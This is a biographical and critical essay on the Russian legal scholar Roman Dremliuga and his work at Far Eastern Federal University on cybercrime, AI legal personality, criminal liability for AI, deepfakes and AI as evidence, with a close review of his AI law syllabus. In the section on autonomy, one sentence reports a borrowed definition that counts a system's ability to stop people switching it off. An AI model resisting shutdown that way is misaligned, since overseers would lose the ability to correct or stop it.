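# Roman Dremliuga: a career in cybercrime law and artificial intelligence at Far Eastern Federal University

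## Education and early work on internet crime, to 2016

Roman Igorevich Dremliuga (Роман Игоревич Дремлюга) is a Russian legal scholar who writes about cybercrime and the law of artificial intelligence (AI). He works at Far Eastern Federal University (FEFU) in Vladivostok, and his first known degree is in mathematics. His surname is commonly spelled either Dremliuga or Dremlyuga in Latin letters, and searching for only one spelling will miss part of his work. *Illicit Drug Trafficking in DarkNet* (2017) uses both spellings on its first page, with a "y" in the English byline and an "i" in his email address.

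Dremliuga graduated in applied mathematics from Far Eastern National University (FENU) in 2003 and defended a PhD thesis on internet crime law in 2007. These dates come from a short biography at the end of FEFU's November 1, 2017 announcement that he would join an international project on AI and trust in technology (FEFU, 2017). The biography doesn't mention a first degree in law, but it is only a few lines long, so he may have one that the university left out.

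### The degree and the university

Dremliuga's degree, translated for convenience as "PhD," is the Candidate of Sciences, the lower of Russia's two research degrees. A Candidate has already written a dissertation and defended it before a dissertation council, a standing panel of scholars with state authority to hear defenses in particular specialties. The higher degree, Doctor of Sciences, requires a second, larger dissertation. Holders add their field to the title, so Dremliuga signed the 2017 darknet article as a Candidate of Legal Sciences.

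The second degree is much rarer than the first. Vladimir Kurilov (Курилов), then director of FEFU's law school, and four co-authors reported that 56 of the school's 105 teachers were Candidates and 16 were Doctors (Курилов, Самусенко and colleagues, 2013, *Юридическая школа Дальневосточного университета*). It was therefore normal for a law teacher in Vladivostok to hold only the first degree.

Far Eastern National University (FENU) is also called Far Eastern State University in English, which is the literal translation of its Russian name, Дальневосточный государственный университет. The English title page of its journal *Pacific Rim* (2010) uses both names, with "Far Eastern National University" at the top and "Far Eastern State University Press" at the bottom. In October 2010 FENU became the base of the government's new Far Eastern Federal University (FEFU), and other universities joined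 in 2011. FEFU then replaced the old faculties and institutes with nine schools, and FENU's Law Institute became the FEFU School of Law. Dremliuga's two dates both fall before the merger, so his degree is from FENU although he works at FEFU.

Legal education in the city is older than either name, though it was interrupted for decades. Курилов and colleagues trace it to the Oriental Institute, which opened in Vladivostok in 1899 as the first higher school east of Lake Baikal and taught some law. A law faculty followed in 1919, but many of its professors emigrated when Soviet power arrived, and from 1923 only institutions in central Russia trained lawyers for the Soviet Far East. The university reopened in 1956, and the ministry approved a law program in 1958. A joint faculty of history and law opened the next year, and a separate law faculty in 1975. The new department long depended on Leningrad,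 where most of its teachers had gone to write their Candidate's theses.

By the time Dremliuga was a student, the law faculty could train its own researchers. In 1993 the national commission that oversees research degrees set up a dissertation council there, the first in the Russian Far East for its specialty, which combined criminal law, criminology and the law on carrying out sentences. From 2001 to 2012 the faculty had two councils. One, led by the criminal lawyer Alexander Korobeev, heard Candidate's and Doctor's dissertations in that specialty and in criminal procedure and forensics. The two councils passed 8 Doctor's dissertations and more than 110 Candidate's dissertations.

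In 2007 a council in Vladivostok was competent to hear a criminal-law thesis on internet crime. FENU is therefore the obvious guess for where Dremliuga defended his, but FEFU gives only the year and subject, not the place.

### Why a thesis on internet crime

Курилов and colleagues considered criminal law the school's strongest subject. They credit the scholar P. S. Dagel with founding a school of thought there that was recognized across the Soviet Union, and they say that more of the university's Doctors of law work in criminal law than in any other branch. They were writing about their own institution, in a section of the journal *Lex Russica* devoted to such portraits, so their praise needs some discounting. The article's list of research topics is better evidence. It includes "internet crime at the turn of the century", along with subjects such as organized crime in the Far East and the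 criminal codes of the Asia-Pacific countries. No researcher is listed for the internet crime topic, but it is very close to the subject of Dremliuga's thesis.

The university founded the Vladivostok Center for the Study of Organized Crime in 1997 together with the US Department of Justice. According to the Terrorism, Transnational Crime and Corruption Center (TraCCC) at George Mason University in Virginia, the Vladivostok center's fellows used court records and other official documents to analyze cases of illegal arms sales, organized crime in shipping and fishing, and drug and human trafficking. They also studied cybercrime and cybersecurity. A young researcher who wanted to study internet crime in Vladivostok would therefore not have had to explain to everyone why the subject mattered, though none of this shows that Dremliuga was a member of the Vladivostok center.

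When Dremliuga defended his thesis, Chapter 28 of Russia's Criminal Code, which covers crimes involving computer information, was about a decade old. He recounts in a later article that Russia had no criminal liability for computer crimes until the 1996 code introduced that chapter. He also mentions a 1983 intrusion into the assembly line of a car factory, probably the first well-known cybercrime in the Soviet Union.

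"Internet crime" can cover more than the crimes in that chapter. Breaking into a computer is an offense against computer information, while selling drugs through a website is a drug offense in which the internet is only the means. Dremliuga's later work covers both kinds, as the darknet article shows.

### The darknet article

That article appeared in the second 2017 issue of the journal *Narkokontrol* ("Drug Control"), ten years after the thesis, and its first keyword is still "internet crime". It is about the sale of drugs on the darknet, a part of the internet reached through software that hides users' identities and locations. Dremlyuga sets out to explain what this trade consists of, why criminals prefer it to other ways of selling, and how the police should respond.

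These questions are more about criminology than about drafting laws. Selling drugs is already a crime wherever the seller does it, but Dremliuga wants to know what the network changes for the seller, because anonymity may stop the police from enforcing even a clear law.

Dremliuga also studied one darknet market himself and considered his findings alongside recent research from abroad. He started from the claim that the darknet was still little studied but was becoming the leading channel for distributing drugs and other psychoactive substances. A study of one market could show how its sellers and buyers deal with each other, but not that such markets were overtaking the street trade, so he had to rely on the other studies for that part of the claim.

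### Publications by 2017

In November 2017, FEFU credited Dremliuga with more than 40 research publications. Nine were in outlets covered by Scopus or Web of Science, the two large international indexes of scholarly work, which Russian universities follow closely. FEFU did not break the total down by subject or year, so it does not show how many of the publications were on internet crime.

The nine indexed publications stand out a little against the school's general output. In their 2013 history, Курилов and colleagues counted 80 articles in foreign journals over the previous five years, fewer than one per teacher. The comparison is rough, because foreign journals are not always indexed and the periods differ. Incentives also changed after the merger, when FEFU began paying its law teachers substantial bonuses for articles in Scopus-indexed journals, books in English and courses taught in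 English.

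## The turn to artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2020

In November 2017, FEFU announced that Google and the Association of Pacific Rim Universities (APRU), a consortium of 50 research universities, had invited Dremliuga to take part in a joint study they were starting. FEFU said the partners wanted to publish a monograph by 2019 and that he planned to write three of its sections, all on artificial intelligence (AI). One would cover the legal and ethical problems of using AI to recognize people and their personal information on social networks. The others would cover the criminal use of AI and its use in preventing crime.

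Dremliuga justified the work by citing systems that could already identify people's preferences over the internet with more than 90 percent success. He thought they threatened privacy and human rights, and that researchers needed to predict the other consequences. He didn't name the systems. The figure is close to the 91 percent accuracy he later cited for a neural network that guessed people's sexual orientation from five dating-site photographs, so he may have had that study in mind.

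### What the project published

The participants first met at Keio University in Japan in December 2017. According to APRU, they had twelve working papers to review by their second meeting, which ended in Hong Kong on September 1, 2018. Each author wrote two drafts and got comments from other participants, whom the project called coaches. Dremliuga was a coach for papers on moral responsibility in war, political bots on Twitter and AI education.

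The resulting book, *AI for Everyone*, came out on January 28, 2020, according to a notice on APRU's website (*AI For Everyone*, 2020). It has only five chapters besides the introduction by Kokuryo, Maracke and Walsh (2020), because some authors preferred to publish elsewhere.

Dremliuga wrote one of the five, a 23-page chapter on how AI would change crime and criminal law that replaced his three planned sections. He discusses criminal uses of AI at length, and he treats the recognition of personal traits both as a tool for criminals and as a reason to restrict some systems. Crime prevention almost disappeared as a topic. He mentions that the Chinese government wanted software to predict crime and unrest, and objects that this fits badly with criminal law because people could then be held liable for a "guilty mind" without a criminal act.

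The editors based the book on the drafts for the Hong Kong meeting, so Dremliuga probably wrote most of his chapter before his 2019 articles on legal personality, although the chapter came out after them.

### Guilt when the weapon can learn

In his chapter for Kokuryo and colleagues, Dremliuga argues that an AI system is not just a "high-tech gun" in the hands of a criminal. Most crimes require a culpable state of mind as well as a harmful act. Courts can easily infer that state of mind when somebody points a pistol at a person and pulls the trigger, because any sane adult knows what will happen. But someone who gives an order to a system that learns and makes its own choices may not foresee the result.

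His hardest example is a military robot. A commander orders it to eliminate all enemy combatants, but the robot has learned human biases and selects targets of one race more often. The result could look like genocide, but genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. The commander had no such intent, so Dremliuga concludes that nobody would be liable. He reaches the same conclusion about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned pro-Nazi phrases from its users, because neither Microsoft nor the person asking it a question intended the answer.

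Dremliuga lists recklessness among the forms of guilt in American, English and Russian law but discusses only intent and negligence, so the argument is incomplete. Recklessness roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. A commander who knew that a robot might choose targets by race and sent it out anyway would seem to be reckless. That wouldn't make him guilty of genocide, but it could make him guilty of another crime.

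Dremliuga is more convincing on negligence. Developers are negligent if they fall below a reasonable standard of care, and AI changes too fast for that standard to become settled. Manufacturers usually defend themselves by showing that they followed the rules of their industry. Dremliuga gives the example of a child who jumps in front of a self-driving car. If the car swerves into the oncoming lane, it breaks the traffic rules and its maker may be liable. If it stays in its lane and kills the child, the maker has followed the rules, so a company could lower its legal risk by building a more dangerous car. Warning the customer doesn't help much either, because nobody can list all the risks of a product that keeps learning after it is sold.

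Dremliuga also wants governments to control who may own and use the most dangerous systems, as they do with guns and explosives. He doesn't think applying the existing rules together is enough, since an American could legally own a gun and an autonomous drone, then combine them into a machine that can kill anywhere in a city. Software without a body worries him more, and it is harder to control because people can copy it. He admits that enforcing a ban might require the state to monitor private computers, and that this could do more harm than good. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Policy* (Dremliuga and Prisekina, 2019), a four-page paper for a software conference, discusses limits on some kinds of AI.

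In the chapter, Dremliuga predicted that criminals would use AI to imitate the voices of relatives or bosses and ask for money. This happened before the book was published. In September 2019 the Russian magazine *Khaker* reported that fraudsters had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and stolen 220,000 euros, a report he cites in his 2021 article on the criminal use of AI. He also predicted software that would adapt to each victim, as a con man does, and still reach as many people as a mass email.

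### Program code in place of law

Crime prevention is more prominent in *Artificial Intelligence as a Social Regulator* (2018), which Dremliuga wrote with Alexey Koshel, a law school colleague with a research degree in political science. They ask whether program code could take over part of the work of law. They define a regulating algorithm as code that automatically controls or influences people's behavior. Such code can set rules, collect information about what people do, detect violations, and apply sanctions.

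Some of their examples are simple. A website that rejects a weak password enforces a rule its operator wrote, and a speed camera only records violations. Fraud-detection software does more, because it learns how a cardholder normally spends and can block a suspicious payment by itself. Facebook's software removes posts automatically, and people review a removal only if the user objects. PredPol, a program for American police, uses years of crime reports to forecast the type, time and place of future offenses.

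Dremliuga and Koshel's case for such systems is mostly practical. They argue that software costs less than a staff of officials, works day and night, makes fewer mistakes and is, with some exceptions, more objective than people. They also see an advantage in its ability to watch the whole population of a large area at once.

But they warn that software can infer things people have chosen not to reveal, such as their political opinions, and that a state could use it to discriminate against the opposition or sexual minorities. Preventing crime could turn into total control of beliefs as well as behavior. Software also reproduces prejudices in its data. If the police spend more time in poor districts, they record more offenses there. A program that learns from those records will send officers back to the same districts, and the new records will seem to confirm its predictions. Finally, they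 worry about security, citing an industry average of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of finished code, any of which might let a hacker interfere with the making or enforcement of rules.

Dremliuga and Koshel conclude that resisting progress is pointless and that intelligent systems "will and should" enter regulation, though with great caution. They base the "should" almost entirely on efficiency. They hardly discuss how a person could challenge a wrong decision or who would answer for it, and their own account of biased policing weakens the claim that machines are more objective. Their evidence that AI already helps to make law is also thin. They cite a Russian system that supports the legislative process, but the functions they list are mostly office work, such as preparing documents, planning and processing minutes, and people still decide the content of the law.

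Dremliuga and Koshel had a grant from the Russian Foundation for Basic Research (RFBR), a state fund, under project number 18-29-16129. Their acknowledgment doesn't include the project's title, but the grant evidently paid for broad research on how digital technology changes law. Other FEFU authors used it for research on state sovereignty in cyberspace, and Dremliuga used it again in 2019 for an article on the legal personality of AI. The English text of the 2019 article names the "Russian Federal Property Fund" instead, which is almost certainly a translator's mistake, since the two bodies share the Russian abbreviation РФФИ.

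### Artificial intelligence as a subject of law

Russian lawyers call anyone or anything that can hold rights and duties a subject of law. The usual English term is "legal person", and the status is called legal personality. Adults, children and companies all have it, though the law limits what children and companies can do with it. If an AI system had legal personality, it might be able to own property, sign a contract or owe damages.

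Dremliuga published two articles on this question in 2019. *Artificial intelligence as a subject of law* (Dremliuga, Mamychev and colleagues, 2019) begins with the common objection that AI lacks something essential, such as a soul, consciousness, feelings or intentions. Critics say a machine that seems to have these only imitates them. Supporters of legal personality for AI answer with analogies to companies, children and animals. An Argentine judge, for instance, had recognized a chimpanzee as a subject of law.

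Dremliuga and colleagues think that neither side has an objective test. Legal systems have recognized idols and geographical features, so there can't be a fixed list of properties that a subject of law must have. Recognition is a decision to treat something as a person, whether or not it is one. They also mention Sophia, a robot that they say formally received the status of a subject of law in Saudi Arabia. Their argument works without this example, which is weak because they rely on a *Forbes* article about the robot's citizenship and don't identify any right or duty that it acquired.

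The company is their most useful analogy. It has no mind of its own, but legislators gave it rights and duties. The authors conclude that a state could formally do the same for AI, and that the legal structures for this already exist.

They take seriously the moral question of whether a state should recognize AI as a subject of law, because people tend to break laws they consider immoral, as Soviet readers did when they copied banned books. They argue that morality grows out of human needs, fears and limitations. It is wrong to "turn off" a person because nobody can turn him on again, whereas a machine can be restarted. People who campaign for new subjects of law have usually relied on a resemblance to existing ones. Advocates for chimpanzees, for example, stress the animals' intelligence and autonomy. In their view, today's AI has too little in common with people for us to have a moral duty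 to recognize it.

The weak step here is the reliance on resemblance. If campaigners appeal to it, that shows what persuades people, but it doesn't follow that resemblance creates a moral duty. Dremliuga also wavers about future AI. In the article, he and his co-authors quote the legal scholar Lawrence Solum, who wrote in 1992 that we would have very good reason to treat AI systems as persons if they behaved the right way and their inner processes were relatively similar to ours. Dremliuga quotes the same passage in his chapter for Kokuryo and colleagues, but at the end of the chapter he writes that we would have no moral obligation even if AI learned to feel emotions and pain. He gives no argument for this stronger claim, which is hard to reconcile with Solum's.

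### Punishing a machine

The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy is the best-known supporter of criminal liability for AI. He argues that because many countries punish companies, they could punish AI systems in a similar way. His equivalent of prison is putting the system out of use for a fixed period.

Dremliuga and colleagues name Australia, Britain, China, France and the United States among the countries where companies can commit crimes, and note that Russian criminal law doesn't apply to companies. They don't develop the point, but it matters to Russian legislators because Russian criminal law has no corporate liability on which to base Hallevy's analogy. Russia would have to accept for machines a kind of liability that it had not accepted for companies.

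The article mentions harsh criticism of Hallevy without going into it, but Dremliuga gives his own reply in the chapter. He argues that punishments work because of human nature. The death penalty matters to someone who fears death, and community service to someone who dislikes monotonous, unpaid work. Like an AI system, a company feels nothing, but punishing it affects the people behind it. Its profits fall, its shares may lose value, and its managers have a reason to obey the law next time. Dremliuga doubts that punishing an AI system would affect its owner or programmer in the same way.

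He may be underestimating Hallevy here, since the owner of an expensive system would certainly feel the loss if a court switched it off for a year. His other, stronger objection is that if the machine can be blamed, the real offenders may escape blame and developers may become less careful. Governments could even blame war crimes on autonomous weapons. He therefore advises legislators not to recognize AI as a legal person in criminal law. The book's editors report that none of the project's contributors supported the idea in the end.

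Much of the 2019 article matches the chapter closely, sometimes almost sentence for sentence, but it omits this argument about punishment. Someone who read only the article would think Dremliuga was more open to legal personality for AI than he was.

### Criteria for a legislator

The other article has a title that seems to contradict all this. In *Criteria for Recognition of AI as a Legal Person* (2019), Dremliuga and his co-authors do offer a list of criteria. But these are questions for a legislator to ask before creating a new legal person, and they don't amount to a test of what the machine is like inside:

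- Does society recognize the new person as one? The authors say that all existing unusual legal persons have wide recognition.
- Can the legal system manage the change? Legislators must consider the rights of existing subjects of law, above all the fundamental rights and freedoms of human beings.
- Why is the change necessary, and what definite benefit would it bring to the state and society?

They conclude from European and American practice that military machines should not be legal persons, and that officers remain liable for the damage the machines do. They see two options for AI in civil life, as a legal person or as an agent in business relations with other legal persons. Militsyna (2022), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that under either option the AI could make deals and sell services itself. Because AI has no intentions in the human sense, the authors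 want a proxy to represent its will.

Militsyna doubts the criterion of social recognition. She asks whether society recognized companies before the law made them persons, or just accepted a useful convention. If the law came first, a lack of recognition today is a weaker objection to legal personhood for AI than Dremliuga and his co-authors suppose.

She also observes that many studies of legal personality for AI focus on robots with bodies, especially humanoid ones, and cites this article as an example. She has a point about this article, although a business agent would not need a body. Besides war machines, the authors single out robots that imitate human behavior, and suggest that legal personality could discourage people from mistreating robots that look very human.

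Her observation is only partly true of the other 2019 article. Dremliuga and his co-authors mention digital assistants and automated legal advisers but draw many of their examples from robots and weapons. Her observation doesn't fit his work from these years as a whole. The article with Koshel is mostly about software, and in the chapter he considers systems that can read people's private traits a greater potential danger than machines that shoot or drive.

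### Ships and deepfakes

In 2020 Dremliuga turned to particular technologies. He and V. V. Gavrilov published an article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* on how international law should deal with crewless ships. This is difficult because much of maritime law assumes that people are on board, for example to keep a lookout or rescue survivors from another ship. The same year he and two other co-authors wrote about American rules for testing and using driverless vehicles. He lists both articles in the bibliography of his 2021 article.

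He had already discussed deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI, in his chapter for Kokuryo and colleagues. Laws against revenge porn are usually written for real images, and he doubted that they would cover generated ones. He thought the usual reasons for these laws, protecting privacy, reputation and intellectual property, did not apply to a fake. His view on reputation is odd, since he also said that a fake can affect the victim in the same way as a real leak.

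In 2020, Dremliuga, S. Zotov (the first author) and two other colleagues published a conference paper on detecting deepfakes. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies, and compares detection algorithms from a time when deepfakes were much cruder than they are now. A computer science index lists it under *Roman Dremliuga*, along with his paper with Prisekina. Of his publications from these years, it is probably the closest to his first degree in applied mathematics.

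## University posts and teaching

By November 2017 Dremliuga held an administrative post as deputy director for development of FEFU's law school, the title FEFU gave him when it announced the Google project. By 2019 he also had a teaching post. *Виртуальная реальность* ("Virtual Reality," 2019), an article on preventing and treating drug addiction, lists him as a docent of the law school, roughly an associate professor.

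He was deputy director in late 2021 too, according to his author note in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Gather and Analyse Evidence* (2021), a paper he wrote with Alexander Korobeev. The note also lists him as head of the master's program "Artificial Intelligence and Big Data" at FEFU's Institute of Mathematics and Computer Technologies. People with research degrees in law rarely run computer science programs, but his first degree in applied mathematics makes the appointment less surprising.

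Dremliuga had probably not headed the program for long. FEFU's 2021 description of the program, which the university's academic council approved on March 4, lists A. S. Klenin as head. Klenin developed the program with the economist E. V. Saprykina, so Dremliuga seems to have taken over a program that others had designed. The journal received his article with Korobeev on October 18, which suggests that he replaced Klenin between March and October. FEFU restructured the institute that summer and may have changed the program's head then.

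### Professor, but not Doctor

*Regulatory Principles of Development, Introduction and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Dremliuga, 2022) lists his next known affiliation as only FEFU's Digital Transformation Academy, without the law school. The journal received the article in June 2022 and accepted it in August.

A note at the end lists him as "Candidate of Sciences (Law), Professor." In Russia "professor" can mean a university post or an academic rank that the state confers. The rank normally requires a Doctor of Sciences degree, which the note doesn't mention, so the title most likely refers to a post. A 2023 syllabus also lists the academy's acting director, A. S. Eremenko, as a Candidate of Technical Sciences and a professor, so FEFU evidently did not reserve the title for Doctors of Sciences.

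Eremenko approved that syllabus on March 3, 2023. It lists Dremliuga as head of the educational program and still a Candidate of Legal Sciences. This is the latest dated evidence of any post he held, and it is more than three years old. He may have changed jobs or defended a second dissertation since then, but none of these documents lists him as a Doctor of Sciences.

### The master's program

The program existed before Dremliuga became its head. FEFU's 2019 description places it in the School of Digital Economy, whose directors approved it on June 17 of that year. By 2021 it belonged to the Institute of Mathematics and Computer Technologies, and FEFU had added "jointly with Sberbank", Russia's largest bank, to its name. The two employers' representatives on the 2021 approval sheet came from other companies, FarPost and Rhonda Software, so it is unclear how much Sberbank contributed to the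 program's design.

Students attend full time for two years and earn 120 credits, 60 in each year. FEFU wants graduates who can use big data and machine learning both to build systems and to make management decisions. The 2021 description lists six tasks for them:

- analyzing data and making decisions with big data and machine learning tools;
- managing analytical work and the department that does it;
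- writing specifications for AI projects;
- designing intelligent automated systems and choosing the hardware and software for them;
- writing the programs and databases for such systems;
- developing machine learning products for data-driven management.

The description links these tasks to two Labor Ministry occupational standards, one for systems analysts and one for big data specialists. The big data standard dates from July 2020, and the 2019 description lists only the standard for systems analysts.

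None of the six tasks involves law. The program introduces law in a first-semester course called "Legal and Ethical Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Technologies." The course is worth three credits, or 2.5 percent of the degree. The earlier of its two known syllabuses lists Dremliuga as the only compiler.

The course's stated purpose is to study legal, ethical and moral standards for AI, robots and autonomous machines in Russia and abroad. FEFU has to link every course to skills that the program is meant to teach, but the three listed for this course are only loosely related to its purpose and do not include knowledge of the law. Two are the general skills of arguing a position and dealing with people from other cultures. The third is managing analytical work in an IT project, which includes finding out why a project has departed from its plan.

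### The AI law and ethics course

The course takes 108 academic hours and has no lectures. Students spend 36 hours in practical classes built around discussion, 36 on an online course and 36 studying alone, and they finish with a pass-or-fail test.

The date of the earlier syllabus is uncertain. The title page has the year 2021, but according to the same page, the Digital Transformation Academy discussed the document on September 27, 2022. The students may have enrolled in 2021. Alternatively, 2022 may be a typing error, because FEFU replaced its course syllabuses on September 27, 2021, according to the program's log of changes. In that case, the course and the academy would be older than the 2022 date suggests.

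Dremliuga divides the classes into eight topics. Six get four hours each, and the two on liability for harm get six hours each, a third of the class time in total.

The first topic is mostly definitions. Students learn the difference between "weak" AI, which performs particular tasks, and "strong" AI, which would have general intelligence like a person's. They also compare machines that people control with autonomous ones. Then they list who has a stake in AI and work out where their interests could conflict. The test questions include the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several.

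In the second topic, students compare the view of AI as an object of law (a thing that people own and use) with the view of AI as a subject of law. The questions closely follow Dremliuga's 2019 articles. Students consider whether it matters if the system passes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, whether it needs a consciousness like ours, and whether it has more in common with animals, companies or people who lack legal capacity. They must also say whether AI could become a subject of criminal, civil, labor or international law, and why. Dremliuga is more careful about the robot Sophia here than he was in print, and asks whether its Saudi citizenship makes it a subject of law.

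The third topic covers existing law. Students study foreign statutes and bills, and consider whether current international law can govern AI in civil life and in war. One question is how California and Arizona differ in regulating driverless vehicles, a subject close to that of his 2020 article.

The fourth topic is national security, which is surprising in a program run with a bank. Students classify threats to Russia using the government's 2017 digital economy program and its 2014 military doctrine, then consider how AI could help counter them. The test is more about policing than war, and covers the advantages of a robot police officer, crime forecasting, and COMPAS, American software that is used in bail decisions and has become a standard example of racial bias.

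For the fifth topic, students examine official decisions that let a machine decide something, and try to set limits on what it may decide. The topic's eleven questions, more than for any other topic, are instead about human rights, and cover access to information, private and family life, and the right to be forgotten. One is whether total surveillance or universal prosperity is more likely. It would work well for starting a class debate but is a poor test question, because a country could have both or neither. Another is whether some kinds of AI could be banned from general use, which Dremliuga had already considered in his chapter for the Google project.

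The sixth and eighth topics cover liability. In the sixth, students study the current rules in Russia and abroad. They need to know when a software developer is liable for a defective product, what counts as a proper precaution, and how a criminal could use AI as a tool. They also discuss the chatbot Tay and the responsibility of a person in authority for acts that appear to break the laws of war. In the eighth, they build their own model of liability for the Russian legal system, including criteria for dividing responsibility between the creators and operators of an AI system.

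Between these two, students are supposed to define the key terms and draft documents setting out the legal and moral basis for using AI in civil and military life. For comparison, they have a bill from the international law firm Dentons and draft rules for driverless vehicles, crewless ships and AI in combat.

This is far too much for 36 hours of classes with computer science students, some of whom may never have studied law. The class plan reads more like a research proposal, and it may have begun as one. In one item, students must define weak and strong AI for later use "in the present study," although the course doesn't include a study. The phrase "AI and AI" keeps appearing, probably because somebody replaced a separate term for autonomous robots with the abbreviation for AI. The 62 test questions are a better guide to what students had to know. Most require a definition, a known case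 or a reasoned opinion, which a programmer could manage after one semester.

### Reading and assessment

The reading list is weaker than the questions. The three main books are a textbook on the theory of AI, a history of robots, and a Russian translation of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a popular book warning that AI could end the human era. None of them is about law. The seven additional readings include a student conference paper and an article on entrepreneurship and technological progress. Only three of the seven are specifically about AI and law. Dremliuga co-wrote two of those, the article with Koshel on AI as a social regulator and one with V. V. Reshetnikov on predictive analytics in law enforcement.

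His 2019 articles on legal personality are not on the list, although eight of the test questions deal with that subject. Students would have had to learn the arguments in class or from the online course. The official documents on the list are the Constitution, the 2006 law on information and the 2017 digital economy program. Russia's national code of AI ethics, signed in October 2021, is not included, which would be natural in a syllabus from September 2021 but strange in one from a year later.

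Students take notes by hand on 30 to 50 pages of a source, answer questions orally and present a project. The marking rules reward independent thought, which suits a course where many questions have no settled answer. To get the best marks in the oral part, a student has to state an opinion and defend it without factual errors. A student who only retells the source fails.

The project assignment in the AI law syllabus is to design a game with rules, characters, missions and levels. It almost certainly comes from another course, since the equipment list includes Photoshop and a Kinect motion sensor, and the assessment section refers to a course on machine vision. What the AI law students had to produce is therefore unknown.

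Dremliuga compiled the 2023 version with A. D. Sinyagina, a teaching assistant, and it covers the same eight topics. FEFU raised the course from three credits to four, or 144 hours, but the hours in the table of topics still add up to 108. The earlier plan for independent study added up to 54 hours, although the course allowed only 36, and the compilers corrected the total to 36.

These documents don't list any courses that Dremliuga taught at the law school, but he presumably taught some as a docent there.

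## Research on AI in investigations and on AI regulation, from 2021

In 2021 Dremliuga published one article on offenders' use of AI and another on investigators' use of it. In the first, which he wrote alone, he argues that AI increases the "public danger" of a crime, a basic concept in Russian criminal law that separates crimes from lesser offenses and affects the punishment. An offender who works through a program never has to meet the victim, so he feels safer. He can also pose as someone else, hide from the police and avoid public condemnation. These worries are reasonable, but they apply almost as well to ordinary email fraud.

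He wrote the second with Alexander Korobeev, the head of criminal law and criminology at FEFU's law school, on the same RFBR grant as his work with Koshel. They ask what an AI system must be like before investigators can use it to gather and analyze evidence. People now sell drugs, encourage suicide and distribute pornography online, and checking all this material by hand would take an enormous staff. Dremliuga and Korobeev say they want to set limits on using AI to analyze social networks, but they hardly mention these networks after the introduction. The article is a review of other people's research.

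### Training and programming

Dremliuga and Korobeev complain that lawyers often misunderstand how developers make AI. They cite a 2019 article by A. A. Vasiliev and Zh. I. Ibragimov, who thought that a person creates a robot's algorithm even if the robot uses a self-learning neural network. In 2020, Vasiliev and another co-author treated programming errors as the most important legal question.

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Developers design the arrangement, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the network performs well enough on examples. Nobody writes the rules the finished network follows, and its developers can predict its behavior only with some probability.

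The paper's example is Google's Go-playing system, described as having beaten several champions after learning from 29 million games against itself. This conflates two systems. The one that learned entirely from its own games proved itself by beating earlier versions of the program, while the version that first beat a human champion had also learned from human games. But the paper's general point is right, and it matters in court because there may be no faulty line of code for a lawyer to find.

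In his solo article, Dremliuga concludes that there is less reason to hold the programmer liable. This doesn't clearly follow, because developers still choose the training data, the goal and the tests. If a company trains a face recognition system on too few Asian faces and sells it to the police in Vladivostok, its mistake is easy to identify even though the code has no bugs.

### Autonomy and opacity

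Dremliuga and Korobeev name two features that distinguish AI from traditional software. The first is autonomy, which means that the system makes the decisions, at least in practice. They borrow a broad definition that includes moving around, having an independent energy supply and being able to stop people from switching the system off. In their own, more modest example, a program takes the time, place and type of a crime, checks camera footage and suggests suspects. The police still have to investigate, but the program has done much of the analysis.

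The second feature is opacity: people cannot inspect or follow the reasons for the system's output. Drawing on a 2016 article by the researcher Jenna Burrell, the authors describe three kinds:

- Legal secrecy, when a network or its design is a company's intellectual property or a state secret.
- Lack of skill, because most people can't read program code, and neural networks require advanced mathematics as well.
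- Complexity beyond human understanding. A system may handle trillions of pieces of data in a space with a thousand dimensions, and even a specialist who knows how it generally behaves will never predict every result.

They consider only the third kind impossible to overcome. A judge could order a company to show its model to the defense, and the defense could hire an expert to examine it. Neither step would help if no expert could tell why the network had picked out the defendant.

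Their main example of harm, the American bail software COMPAS, fits poorly because it is not a deep neural network. It was opaque because its maker kept the formula secret, and a court could order the formula disclosed. They say the software was biased against Black defendants, although race was not one of its inputs, and that the authorities used it for nearly ten years before anyone discovered the problem. They also treat the bias as proven, although the finding came from journalists at ProPublica and the company disputed it. The company argued that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

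### Seven requirements

Dremliuga and Korobeev require seven properties of a system for use in criminal cases:

- It only advises. An officer makes the decision and consciously accepts or rejects the advice.
- It uses data lawfully. The data identify people as little as possible, and any intrusion into private life is proportionate to the risk that it removes.
- Its data are known in detail, including who collected them, how, and how representative they are.
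- People can challenge any of its conclusions and see how probable the system considered each one.
- It is accurate, and its users keep checking this. A program that guesses a writer's age from a text will get worse as people's style changes.
- Its use is responsible, which means that the police consider the effects on society as well as the technical performance.
- It can explain its results at least as well as a human forensic expert.

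The list comes from a 2018 article by Marion Oswald and colleagues about a program that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. The original list has an eighth item, ownership, which covers who owns the algorithm and whether contracts could prevent the police from examining it. Dremliuga and Korobeev leave this item out without comment, although it deals directly with legal secrecy.

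They explain proportionality with the example of littering. It would be disproportionate, they say, to identify people who drop litter in the street by accessing all their financial data or a month of their movements. Suppose a camera films a man dropping a bottle outside a station but doesn't capture his face. A month of phone location records might well identify him, particularly if he passes the station every day. But they would also reveal where he sleeps, which doctor he sees and whether he attends opposition meetings, which is far too much to learn about someone for dropping a bottle. The same search might be justified if the police were looking for a kidnapper.

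The example is harder than the paper makes it look. The paper mentions only the data of the people who litter, but the police don't yet know who the man is, so they would have to search the records of everyone who used the station. The privacy of all those people has to count too.

The station example also shows why their definition of accuracy, the share of correct answers, is too simple. If 10,000 people passed and one of them dropped the bottle, a program that cleared everybody would be right 99.99 percent of the time but useless. A program that correctly cleared 99 percent of the innocent people would still flag about 100 of them.

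The first requirement conflicts with the authors' account of autonomy. If the system makes the decisions in practice, a rule alone won't turn it into an adviser. They warn against officers who simply approve whatever the program recommends, but don't explain how to prevent this. They find a similar warning in the European Ethical Charter on AI in judicial systems, from a commission of the Council of Europe. The charter also requires certified systems, outside audits and protection against discrimination.

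### Opaque systems as evidence

Dremliuga and Korobeev give three different answers to whether investigators may use opaque systems. In the body of the article, they say investigators should use only systems whose logic specialists can follow, and they compare using anything else to finding suspects by reading coffee grounds. In the abstract and the discussion, they urge only extreme caution. In the conclusion, they say that opacity makes AI harder to use but doesn't rule it out completely, and that it is too early to decide.

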